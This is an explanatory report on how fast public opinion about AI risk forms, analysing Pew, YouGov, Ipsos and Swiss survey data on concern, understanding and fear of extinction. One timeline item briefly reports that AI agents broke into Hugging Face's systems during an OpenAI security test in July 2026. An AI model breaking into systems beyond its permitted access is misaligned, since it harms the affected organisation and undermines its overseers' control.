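# How Fast the Public Forms Opinions About AI Risk

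## What public opinion about AI risk consists of

Public opinion about AI risk is what people outside the field know, feel and want done about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. The possible harms range from lost jobs to advanced systems escaping human control and killing people on a vast scale, a possibility many AI researchers take seriously. Pollsters have asked the public about AI for years, and more often since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

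The main question is how long the public takes to notice a powerful technology that arrives quickly, understand it, worry about it and ask for rules. No single date can answer this, because the public may do one of these things years before another, or never do some of them.

### Five components

Awareness means having heard of AI or of a particular risk from it. Understanding, which is harder to acquire, means holding roughly correct beliefs about what AI systems can do and how they could cause harm. Concern means saying, when asked, that AI or a given risk is worrying. Salience is how high an issue ranks against others when people name their priorities or decide how to vote. Demand for oversight is support for rules on AI, and ranges from agreeing with a pollster that the government should do more, which takes little effort, to voting on the issue.

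Carol is a hypothetical dental receptionist in Ohio. In early 2023 she has heard of AI on the radio and would truthfully tell a pollster so, but she thinks the word means robots. She has awareness without understanding, as many people do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of polling for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a British survey in which a quarter of respondents thought AI simply meant robots. The next year Carol's clinic buys a chatbot. She learns what it does well, where it invents things and how a fraudster might use it, and she likes it anyway. She now has understanding without concern, which is also fairly common, since people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it.

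By 2025 Carol fears for her job. When a pollster asks, she says AI worries her, but she names rent as the country's biggest problem. After her clinic cuts its front desk by half, she names AI first. She still doesn't want a new law, because she doesn't trust Congress to write one.

The components can also develop in reverse order. If someone had asked Carol in 2023 whether the government should regulate AI carefully, she would probably have said yes, even though she still pictured AI as robots. So a rise in one component is weak evidence that the next will rise, and demand for oversight may be high even when the other four components are low.

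How fast opinion appears to form depends on whether one measures concern or salience, because people can worry about many issues at once but have limited attention. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison write in Good Authority (2024) that importance is relative, so when voters start to care more about one issue they may care less about others, as when a pandemic takes their minds off immigration. Concern about AI can therefore rise for years while its salience stays flat because other issues are more pressing.

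Kustov and Dennison also explain why broad agreement often produces no law. Majorities of Americans support gun control in polls, yet bills meet fierce opposition from an "issue public", political scientists' term for a small group that cares intensely about one topic and votes on it. Likewise, "demand for oversight" of AI can mean a large majority that favors regulation or a handful of people who would change their vote over it, and these are very different levels of demand. Dreksler and colleagues similarly caution that a person's opposition to some use of AI reveals little about whether that opposition will affect her political behavior.

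### What pollsters ask

To measure awareness of AI, pollsters mostly ask people how much they have heard or read about it. Understanding is harder to measure, and pollsters usually ask people to rate their own. For example, Quinnipiac University pollsters (2026) asked Americans in April 2025 and again in March 2026 how much they "feel" they know about AI, from a great deal to hardly anything. The answers measure confidence, which can differ from the knowledge a test would measure. When the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 which products used AI, only 28% correctly classified the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Dreksler and colleagues point out that few surveys include such a test.

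The best-known question about concern comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Questions like this are easy to confuse with questions that ask for forecasts. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), for example, reports how many people expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Someone about to retire might expect that and not mind. Headlines often report forecasts and worries together, but a forecast is closer to understanding than a worry is, because it can turn out right or wrong.

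Surveys traditionally measure salience with an open-ended question, which people answer in their own words, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" A closed-ended question offers a list of answers, which can change the results considerably. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from after the 2008 presidential election, when interviewers asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% of those who saw it on a list of five issues, but named by only 35% of those who had no list. People may worry about AI without thinking of it as a political issue, so listing it could plausibly raise its share even more, and omitting it could make it disappear from the results. Someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot might well choose "Jobs and the economy" if AI isn't on the list.

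The open-ended question confuses important issues with current problems, though an issue can be important to people without being a problem at the moment. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue". The answers were strikingly similar and mostly reflected how bad people thought things were. Jennings and Wlezien concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". The word "today" in the standard question may also matter. For decades, few Americans named global warming in reply to it, but in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found more concern about warming and the environment when they used a new version. Many people expect the gravest harms from AI to come in the future, so the standard question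 probably understates how much they care about those too.

Polls about AI rules often ask whether people agree with a statement. Pew Research Center notes that less educated and less informed people are more inclined to agree, whatever the statement is. Most people are not well informed about AI, so asking whether they agree that "AI should be carefully regulated" will tend to overstate demand for oversight, compared with offering a choice between two opposing statements.

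### Who answers

Almost all of this polling now happens online, using two kinds of sample. For a probability-based panel, a polling organisation draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, invites the people it reaches to join, and surveys them from time to time. For an opt-in sample, it recruits volunteers through advertisements, reward websites and similar sources, then uses quotas or weights to make them resemble the population.

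Opt-in samples are cheaper than probability samples and are the norm in AI surveys. Dreksler and colleagues report that, in a database of AI surveys from 2014 to 2023, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six sources of survey respondents in 2021, three of each kind. About 5,000 American adults from each source answered the same questionnaire, and their answers were checked against 28 figures from high-quality government data, such as voting records and health statistics. The probability-based panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who say yes to anything. In the opt-in samples, 8%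 of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels. When a survey asks about a rare belief, such as that AI will soon wipe out humanity, a few per cent of careless yeses could make up much of the result.

The one large error all three probability-based panels made was to overestimate turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people who join panels and stay on them are more engaged in politics than other people. Panel members may also have firmer views on AI policy.

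Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further and argue that random sampling is no longer a useful sign of quality. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, and Pew Research Center runs its own probability-based panel. The Pew figures are also five years old. The dispute matters less for measuring how fast opinions form, because an error that stays the same size in every survey drops out when one result is subtracted from another. An error that changes between surveys, for example because a firm switches suppliers, can distort the measured change.

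### Asking the same thing twice

In a repeated cross-section, a pollster puts the same question to a new sample each time, which shows change in the total but not who changed. If 40% of adults say in March that AI worries them and 40% say so in September, it may be that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of the public stopped worrying while another tenth started. Only panel data, meaning answers from the same people at both dates, can distinguish these cases.

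A probability-based panel is a pool of people from which a polling organisation can draw a different subset for every survey, as Pew Research Center now often does. Results from a panel are therefore panel data only if analysts match each person's answers across dates. Otherwise, they are a repeated cross-section.

To track opinion over time, surveys have to keep both the question's wording and the surrounding questionnaire the same, since people who have just answered ten questions about AI are more likely to name it as a national problem. Few questions about AI meet this standard over more than a couple of years. Researchers do have long series about machines and work. Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time* records that the US National Science Foundation asked Americans in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs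 than they eliminated, but this is a question about factories. Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a tour of polling since 1965, covers automation at work, a computer that won a television quiz and voice assistants on phones, but no two of its polls measure the same thing.

Money is part of the reason few surveys have tracked opinion about AI for long. A German monitor polled a thousand people a month on AI from 2020 until 2024, and a British government series ran from 2019 to 2022. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no tracker of AI attitudes in the United States, though some individual questions had been tracked. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) relies on one that the polling firm YouGov has asked American workers since January 2021. A full tracker came only in July 2026, when Athena Insights launched *Americans on AI* (2026), which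 asks 1,000 to 2,000 members of a probability-based panel the same core questions every two weeks.

Survey series that continue for years often become hard to compare over time because their questions change. From 2023 to 2025, Pew Research Center asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, then changed the wording. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) marks the change with a dotted line in its chart. Until June 2025, YouGov respondents rated every issue, then chose the most important from those they rated highest. Since then, they have picked the most important issue from a full list. A jump in either series when its question changed could come from the new question.

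Identical wording doesn't fully solve the problem either, because what "AI" refers to has changed. A person who heard "AI" in 2021 may have thought of film robots or a voice assistant, and in 2026 she may think of the chatbot she used that morning. What people have in mind seems to affect their answers considerably. In 2025 polls, Americans split about evenly when Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, but leaned heavily towards concern when Pew asked about AI in general. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter secondraven repeated one of these polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers and concluded that they had different things in mind when they heard "AI". The sample is small and the evidence is thin, but the explanation is plausible.

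### Exposure and time

Three things might move opinion. Direct exposure is first-hand contact with AI or its effects: using it, working beside it, losing work to it, or living near its infrastructure, such as data centres. Exposure through news is learning of AI events from media, experts or politicians. Elapsed time is how long the technology has been widely known, which can matter even when nothing happens, because ideas spread slowly from person to person, parties take time to settle on positions, and older people die while younger ones come of age.

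Since 2022, direct exposure to AI and news coverage of it have both grown as time has passed, which makes the three factors very hard to separate. According to Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who say they use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, though a change in wording may account for some of the increase. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also describes growing use of AI at work and in private life, based on surveys in April, August and November 2025.

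Hypothetically, concern about AI might rise by 5 points a year for three years while the share of people who use AI rises by 10 points a year. Concern could be rising by 5 points with each year that passes, regardless of use, or by 5 points with each 10-point increase in use, regardless of how much time passes. Both explanations fit the data, but they predict different results if AI improves so quickly that use jumps by 30 points in a single year. Concern would rise by 5 points that year under the first explanation and by 15 under the second. Whether public opinion can keep up with faster AI progress depends on which explanation is closer to the truth, and three years of steady growth can't settle that.

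Comparing people at a single date controls for elapsed time, since everyone has lived through the same months. But people who use AI have mostly chosen to, and those who already feared it may have stayed away, so a difference between users and non-users is not necessarily an effect of use. It can also be hard to tell direct exposure from news coverage. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre near the respondent's home rose 12 points in four months, while general views of AI held steady. Direct exposure may explain the rise, but a respondent can oppose a data centre near her home without having one there, and may know of them only from the news.

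Sudden events offer a better chance, provided that someone was polling just before and just after. Four dates help with orientation:

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT and sets off what The Columbian's *U.S. workers fear tech could take jobs* calls "an AI frenzy".
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement, with the heads of several leading AI companies among the signatories, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
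- July 2026: AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test, one of several such incidents in 2026.
- November 2026: Americans vote in the first midterm elections since ChatGPT's release, the previous ones having taken place three weeks before it.

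## Concern about AI since ChatGPT: how to measure its speed

Concern about AI among Americans jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the national figure has hardly moved since. The main evidence is Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement, which it has put to American adults six times. People can answer that they are more concerned, more excited or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

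| Field dates | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Dec 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| Jul 31–Aug 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| Aug 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Jun 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Jun 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 people in 2022 and 11,201 in 2023, but only 5,410 in 2024, 5,023 in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. The smaller samples make small recent changes harder to detect.

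Interviews for the 2022 survey began on December 12, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Concern was then only a point higher than a year earlier. It jumped between mid-December 2022 and the end of July 2023, while millions of people were trying the chatbot or hearing about it from others. The May 2023 statement on extinction also came out during that period, so the timing alone can't show which event mattered most.

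The 2021 survey is the only one from before ChatGPT's launch, and Pew worded it slightly differently. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. The answers were almost the same in 2022 under the new wording, so the wording probably made little difference, unless its effect cancelled out a real shift in opinion.

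Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot also grew, from 26% to 33%, but on its own this would have left the national level of concern about the same, because in December 2022 people who had heard a lot were less worried than people who had heard a little (31% compared with 39%).

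### Two speeds from one series

The speed of a change in opinion is the number of percentage points it moves per unit of time. Counting from the middle of each survey week, the whole Pew series covers 4.64 years, from November 4, 2021 to June 25, 2026. Concern rose from 37% to 52%:

15 points ÷ 4.64 years = 3.2 points a year

The jump took place between December 15, 2022 and August 3, 2023, which is 231 days, or 0.63 years. Concern rose from 38% to 52%:

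14 points ÷ 0.63 years = 22 points a year, or 1.8 points a month

Concern rose about seven times as fast during the jump as it did on average over the whole period. It gained 15 points in total, 14 of them in a seventh of the time. It rose by one point in the 13 months before the jump and had no net change in the almost three years afterward.

The average of 3.2 points a year therefore describes no part of the series. A forecast that extended it from August 2023 would have put the share of Americans more concerned than excited at 61% by June 2026, but the actual share was 52%. A forecast that extended the rate during the jump would have put the share at 116%.

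The average also depends heavily on the starting date. Concern has risen by 3.2 points a year since November 2021 and by 4.0 points a year since December 2022, but it hasn't risen at all since August 2023. Someone could therefore quote Pew accurately to show either that concern is growing fast or that it has stopped growing.

Even 22 points a year, or 1.8 points a month, is an average, because Pew has no readings from inside the interval. Concern must have grown at least that fast at some point, and if the whole rise happened in April and May 2023, it grew by 7 points a month. A Pew researcher told TechNewsWorld, in *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, that a 14-point movement in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion". Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and then stayed within two points of its new level for almost three years, which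 is a more useful description than any single speed.

The plateau may partly come from the way Pew asks the question, because someone who has already answered "more concerned" has no way to report greater concern. A woman who was slightly wary in August 2023 and badly frightened in June 2026 would give the same answer both times. The plateau therefore shows that the share of people answering "more concerned" stopped growing, but not whether those people became more worried.

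Other pollsters separate the worried from the unworried differently. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that used probability samples. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, but by very different margins. Pew, which offers a middle answer, found 52% negative and 9% positive. Quinnipiac, which asked about harm and good, found 55% negative and 34% positive.

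These differences cause problems only when someone mixes the polls. Comparing Pew's 18% "more excited" in 2021 with Quinnipiac's 34% in 2026 would suggest that American enthusiasm for AI had nearly doubled, when in Pew's own series it has halved. Roser also gives the ratio of worried to excited people, which rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Most of that change, too, came during the jump, since the ratio was already about five to one in August 2023.

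### Chance and a two-point change

Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 50% to 52%. Two points in a year would be well over half the long-run average speed, so it matters whether the rise is real or due to chance differences between the samples.

If both samples were simple random samples, in which every adult had the same chance of selection, the standard error of each result would be √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure.

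For 2025: √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 5,023) = 0.00705, or 0.705 points

For 2026: √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 3,488) = 0.00846, or 0.846 points

Errors in two independent samples sometimes add up and sometimes cancel out, so the standard error of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two:

√(0.705² + 0.846²) = 1.10 points

Pollsters usually report a 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 2.2 points here. The measured rise is 2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 4.2.

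But Pew's surveys aren't simple random samples. Pew interviews extra Asian American adults to get better estimates for them, then weights the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Weighting makes the results less precise, because some people's answers count for more than others'. The design effect is the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance (the square of the standard error).

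Pew's published margins already include it. They are 1.6 points for 2025, in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and 1.8 points for 2026, in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). Simple random samples of the same sizes would have had margins of about 1.4 and 1.7. Squaring the ratio of the published margin to the simple one gives design effects of roughly 1.3 and 1.2. In other words, the 5,023 interviews in 2025 were worth about 3,750 from a simple random sample. The margin for the difference is now:

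√(1.6² + 1.8²) = 2.4 points

So the change lies somewhere between a fall of 0.4 points and a rise of 4.4, and the data can't distinguish a small rise from no change. The true uncertainty may differ a little from this. Pew draws both samples from one panel, so some people may have answered in both years. Because people tend to give similar answers each time, any overlap would make the estimated change more precise than the formula implies. Pew also rounds its results, so a rise of 1.2 points, from 50.4% to 51.6%, would appear as two points.

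The 14-point jump in 2023 is far too large to be sampling error. Even with a design effect of 2, larger than either of those above, its standard error would be about 0.9 points, roughly a fifteenth of the jump. Sampling error matters more for the plateau. The measured change between August 2023 and June 2026 was zero, with a margin of about 2 points, so concern could have risen or fallen by up to 0.7 points a year without Pew detecting it.

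These margins don't account for people who never take part. The 2026 survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting everyone lost between the first invitation to join the panel and the final questionnaire. If the other 97% differ in ways that weighting can't correct, the measured level of concern is wrong, though a constant error wouldn't affect the measured change over time.

### Opposite movements since 2023

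Pew's national figure stood still after 2023 partly because large groups moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down the share who are more concerned than excited by age:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
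| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group during the jump. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, perhaps because they fear for their job prospects, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, so the younger group is now the more worried of the two. Concern in the other two age groups changed by only two or three points.

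Concern among young people has been rising by 4.5 points a year since August 2023, and by almost 9 points a year since August 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, it has been falling by about 4 points a year. Public opinion has kept changing since 2023, although the national total alone suggests that it stopped.

Age groups have wider margins of error than the whole sample. In 2025, Pew Research Center interviewed 761 people under 30 and reported a margin of 4.2 points for them, compared with 3.1 points for those aged 50 to 64. If each group made up the same share of the sample in 2023 and 2026, the margin for the change between those years would be about 6 points for people under 30 and 4 for the older group. Rises and falls of 12 or 13 points are much larger than these margins. Year-to-year changes within a group, such as the three-point dip among people under 30 in 2024, are often too small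 to interpret. Ageing also changes who is in each group, but three years of it replaces only a fifth of the people aged 50 to 64.

Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions too. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs* (2026), the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46% in 2023 to 56% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 59% to 49%. These 10-point changes nearly cancel out in the national total. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Neither party's moderates changed significantly.

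This looks like early partisan sorting, in which supporters of different parties move apart on an issue. The case is unusual because the parties first converged, were one percentage point apart in 2025, and then separated with their positions reversed. The change of president in January 2025 may explain part of it, since Democratic concern was still 46% in August 2024 and rose only after that. But Republican concern had already fallen to 55% by August 2024, so something else must have started that decline.

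### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss study, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), offers a cleaner comparison of opinion before and after ChatGPT, because the researchers asked the same questions both times and finished the first survey more than nine months before the launch. They surveyed 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They set quotas for age, gender and language region, weighted the answers to match the population, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

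Respondents first read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. It told them to think of systems in use today and to ignore film machines such as Skynet. They then considered seven decisions that an AI system might make:

- detecting fake news
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- diagnosing an illness
- choosing job applicants for interview
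- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each one, they rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, and said how the work should be divided between people and machines.

Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share who wanted humans to decide with no help from AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. The milder answers changed less; "rather unacceptable", for example, went from 23.4% to 22.0%. Most people in both years preferred some mix of human and AI decision-making.

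These figures give a speed of about 4 points a year for outright rejection, but they have the same problem as Pew's average. If Swiss opinion, like American opinion, hardly moved before ChatGPT, the whole rise took place in the eight months after the launch, and the speed was closer to 9 points a year. Two surveys aren't enough to tell which speed is right. In the second survey, only 3.6% said they had never heard of ChatGPT, and 45% had tried it.

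Baumann and colleagues also conclude that differences between groups widened. On medical diagnosis, average acceptance on the five-point scale fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least education but barely changed among university graduates (2.97 to 2.92). Women's acceptance fell from 2.57 to 2.32 and men's from 2.94 to 2.80. The gap widened most between language regions. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide about ending a therapy rose from 30% to 56%, while the share of German speakers rose from 28% to 32%.

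The evidence that some of these gaps widened is weak. The study tests whether a gap exists in each survey, which is easier to show than growth between surveys. In its regressions, the gap in acceptance of AI diagnosis between the least educated and graduates grew from 0.28 points in 2022 to 0.49 in 2023. The standard error of that 0.21-point increase is about 0.14, so chance could explain it. The evidence is weaker still for the gap between men and women on the same question, which grew by 0.14 with a standard error of 0.15. It is much stronger for the language gap on ending therapy, which grew by 0.34 with a standard error of 0.10 on the measure of how much control humans should have. But the study compares dozens of gaps, and a few will look large by chance.

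The study can't show that ChatGPT caused the shift, and Baumann and colleagues write only that the boom in generative AI "is associated with" lower acceptance. One difficulty is that the two samples contain different people. Quotas make the samples alike in age, gender and language, but they may still have differed from the start in their interest in technology or their suspicion of it.

A larger difficulty is the lack of a comparison group without ChatGPT, since everyone in Switzerland lived through the same 17 months. Anything else that happened in those months could also explain a change in concern. Swiss news coverage of AI rose steeply, and the bank Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, which might have made people warier of how banks decide on loans, whether or not they use AI.

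People may also have changed what they picture as AI, for instance from specialized medical software to a chatbot that makes things up. The questionnaire opened with a definition meant to prevent this, but Baumann and colleagues can't be sure it worked.

Interviewing the same people twice would have removed only the first difficulty. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, researchers would need to compare people whose exposure to it differed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The Swiss survey asked whether people had used ChatGPT, but most users had chosen to use it, and their existing opinions may have influenced that choice.

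### Other countries

The polling firm Ipsos has asked the same questions about AI in many countries each year. According to its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), attitudes moved suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Ipsos attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. Pew's American surveys, which used different questions, show the same jump and plateau, so the American pattern is less likely to come from some peculiarity of Pew's panel or of American politics.

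In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, however, an average of 50% said that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 51% said they made them excited. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so people can agree with both, and many do. This accounts for some of the contrast with Pew's 52% and 9%, but probably not all of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts the Ipsos questions from 2022 to 2025 and describes an uneven increase in optimism across the surveyed countries. So opinion can move quickly after a new technology appears without everyone becoming more worried.

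Britain is among the more anxious countries. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons say AI products make them nervous and 29% say they are excited, down 8 points from 2025. This drop in excitement is larger than any one-year change in Pew's national figures since 2023. It is probably real, because if the samples were about 1,000 people, a common size for national polls, the margin of error on the change would be around 4 points.

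## Understanding of AI and belief that it could end in catastrophe

Pollsters have measured the public's worry about AI far more often than its understanding of AI.

### What people know

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American adults how well they understood what AI is, and 62% said a great deal or a fair amount. When asked about the issues surrounding AI, 55% said they understood them. Confidence fell with age. Among adults under 30, 34% said they understood AI a great deal, compared with 5% of people aged 65 and over. CBS News (2026) found the same pattern. Young people use AI more and probably do know more about it, but these figures are all self-ratings.

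It is unclear whether public understanding of AI has improved since 2022. Measuring a change would require repeating the same knowledge test every year or so, and few surveys include such a test. People who use a chatbot every day have presumably learned something about what it gets wrong, but that is a guess.

Unlike awareness, understanding can also go out of date. Carol, the dental receptionist, learned in 2024 what her clinic's chatbot did well and badly. If she believes exactly the same things in 2026, she understands AI less well than she did in 2024. So a public that learns at a steady pace could fall further behind if AI progress speeds up.

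Beliefs about what AI can do give a rough idea of how people picture that technology. Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to compare AI with people who do various things professionally, both now and a decade from now. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, better than the professionals:

| Ability | Better now | Better in a decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
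| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |

About 750 people rated each ability (each respondent rated 15 of the 22), so changes of two or three points are too small to interpret. The largest gain was 9 points, for medical diagnosis. As a group, respondents expected AI to be only a little better in 2036 than in 2026.

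This isn't quite a knowledge test, because nobody knows the answers for 2036 and "better than a professional" is vague even today. But people who follow AI closely have also underestimated its progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted.

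### Knowledge, fear and the experts

People who say they know more about AI are more likely to be concerned that it could end the human race. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a late 2024 YouGov survey in which 36% of Americans had this concern, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In April 2023, YouGov found the same concern among 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% of people who never used them.

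Regular users of AI are more optimistic about it than Americans overall. In June, YouGov (2025) found that 51% of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to affect society positively, compared with 26% of all Americans. Some people probably think both that AI is useful and that it might kill everyone, and the two beliefs are compatible.

Understanding AI may not be what makes people fear it. In April 2023, adults under 30 were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% compared with 30%). They also say they understand AI better, so age could account for much of the link. Careless answering may account for some of it too. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and one in ten respondents in that survey were at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including an alien invasion. Someone who ticks "concerned" for everything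 might also tick "a great deal" when asked how much they know. But careless answering can't be the whole explanation, because frequent users and people who never used AI were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%).

AI researchers' estimates are a benchmark for the public's beliefs. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

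In September 2026, Politico polled 2,064 Americans, and 63% thought AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. According to Interfax's Russian report on the same poll, *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. Another 15% thought the risk extremely low, 7% saw none, and the rest couldn't say.

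The 17% who were almost certain clearly disagree with the typical researcher of 2023. The others may not disagree, because Politico's respondents chose a verbal description while the researchers gave numbers, and someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% could reasonably call that a serious risk. Researchers may also have changed their minds in the three years between the surveys. So the comparison is weak evidence that the public overestimates the danger, and it doesn't show whether people could explain how a catastrophe would happen.

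### The extinction question in Britain

Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three causes they think are most likely to lead to human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, about a third of a point a year. It then reached 17% about 15 months later, a rise of 8 points a year. If all of the later rise came after ChatGPT's launch, it took about six months, which would match the timing of the jump in Pew's American series.

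AI was the only cause on the list to gain in those 15 months, but it still ranked far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Despite that gain, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event was likely in their own lifetime hardly changed, at 9% to 11%. In another YouGov survey from that period, 52% said their first thoughts about AI concerned everyday matters such as jobs, while 17% thought first of its apocalyptic potential.

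In Britain, public support for government planning against AI threats grew well before the public came to expect them. In 2023, 64% wanted the government to develop contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016, which implies support of about 27% in 2016 and 44% in 2022. Before ChatGPT, support for planning rose by about 17 points, while the share who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by two.

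A question that allows at most three answers works much like a salience question, because one cause can lose ground when another gains. YouGov's American survey of August 2025 used the same list, and 16% chose AI. Republicans chose it more often than Democrats (18% compared with 12%), but Democrats had used more of their choices on other dangers, with 56% naming climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a later survey of several Western countries, in which between 9% and 16% of people in each country chose AI. None of these countries had passed the British level of 2023.

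### The extinction question in the United States

The American series begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), whose title question ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth?" YouGov put it to 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023, and to between 1,000 and 2,000 people on most later occasions. YouGov asked again that November, and then at intervals until spring 2026. The share who were very or somewhat concerned changed as follows:

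| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- |
| Apr 3, 2023 | 46% |
| Nov 20, 2023 | 43% |
| Nov 27–Dec 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| Jun 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points in 20 months, or 6 points a year, and then rose by 9 points in 16 months, or almost 7 points a year. Comparing only the start and end of the series would show almost no change over three years.

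The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the margin for the difference between two surveys of that size is √(3.8² + 3.8²) = 5.4 points. The recovery since late 2024 is well above that, and the fall before it was even larger, but the two-point rise between June 2025 and spring 2026 could easily be chance. In the surveys where YouGov reports the most worried group separately, its size hardly changed, with 19% very concerned in April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in 2026.

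The question was the last of three in April 2023, but in 2026 it came at the end of a long survey about AI, after respondents had rated their concern about deepfakes, surveillance, harmful weapons and other possible results. Rating these may have made people more worried, so concern might have been below 45% if YouGov had asked the 2026 sample only three questions.

Pew's question about general concern shows no such dip. One plausible reason is that general unease can come from daily experience, such as a bad chatbot answer or a worry about work, while people know of extinction only from the news, films and conversation. Fear of extinction may therefore fade when news coverage does. However, the two pollsters use different kinds of sample, and nobody has tested this explanation.

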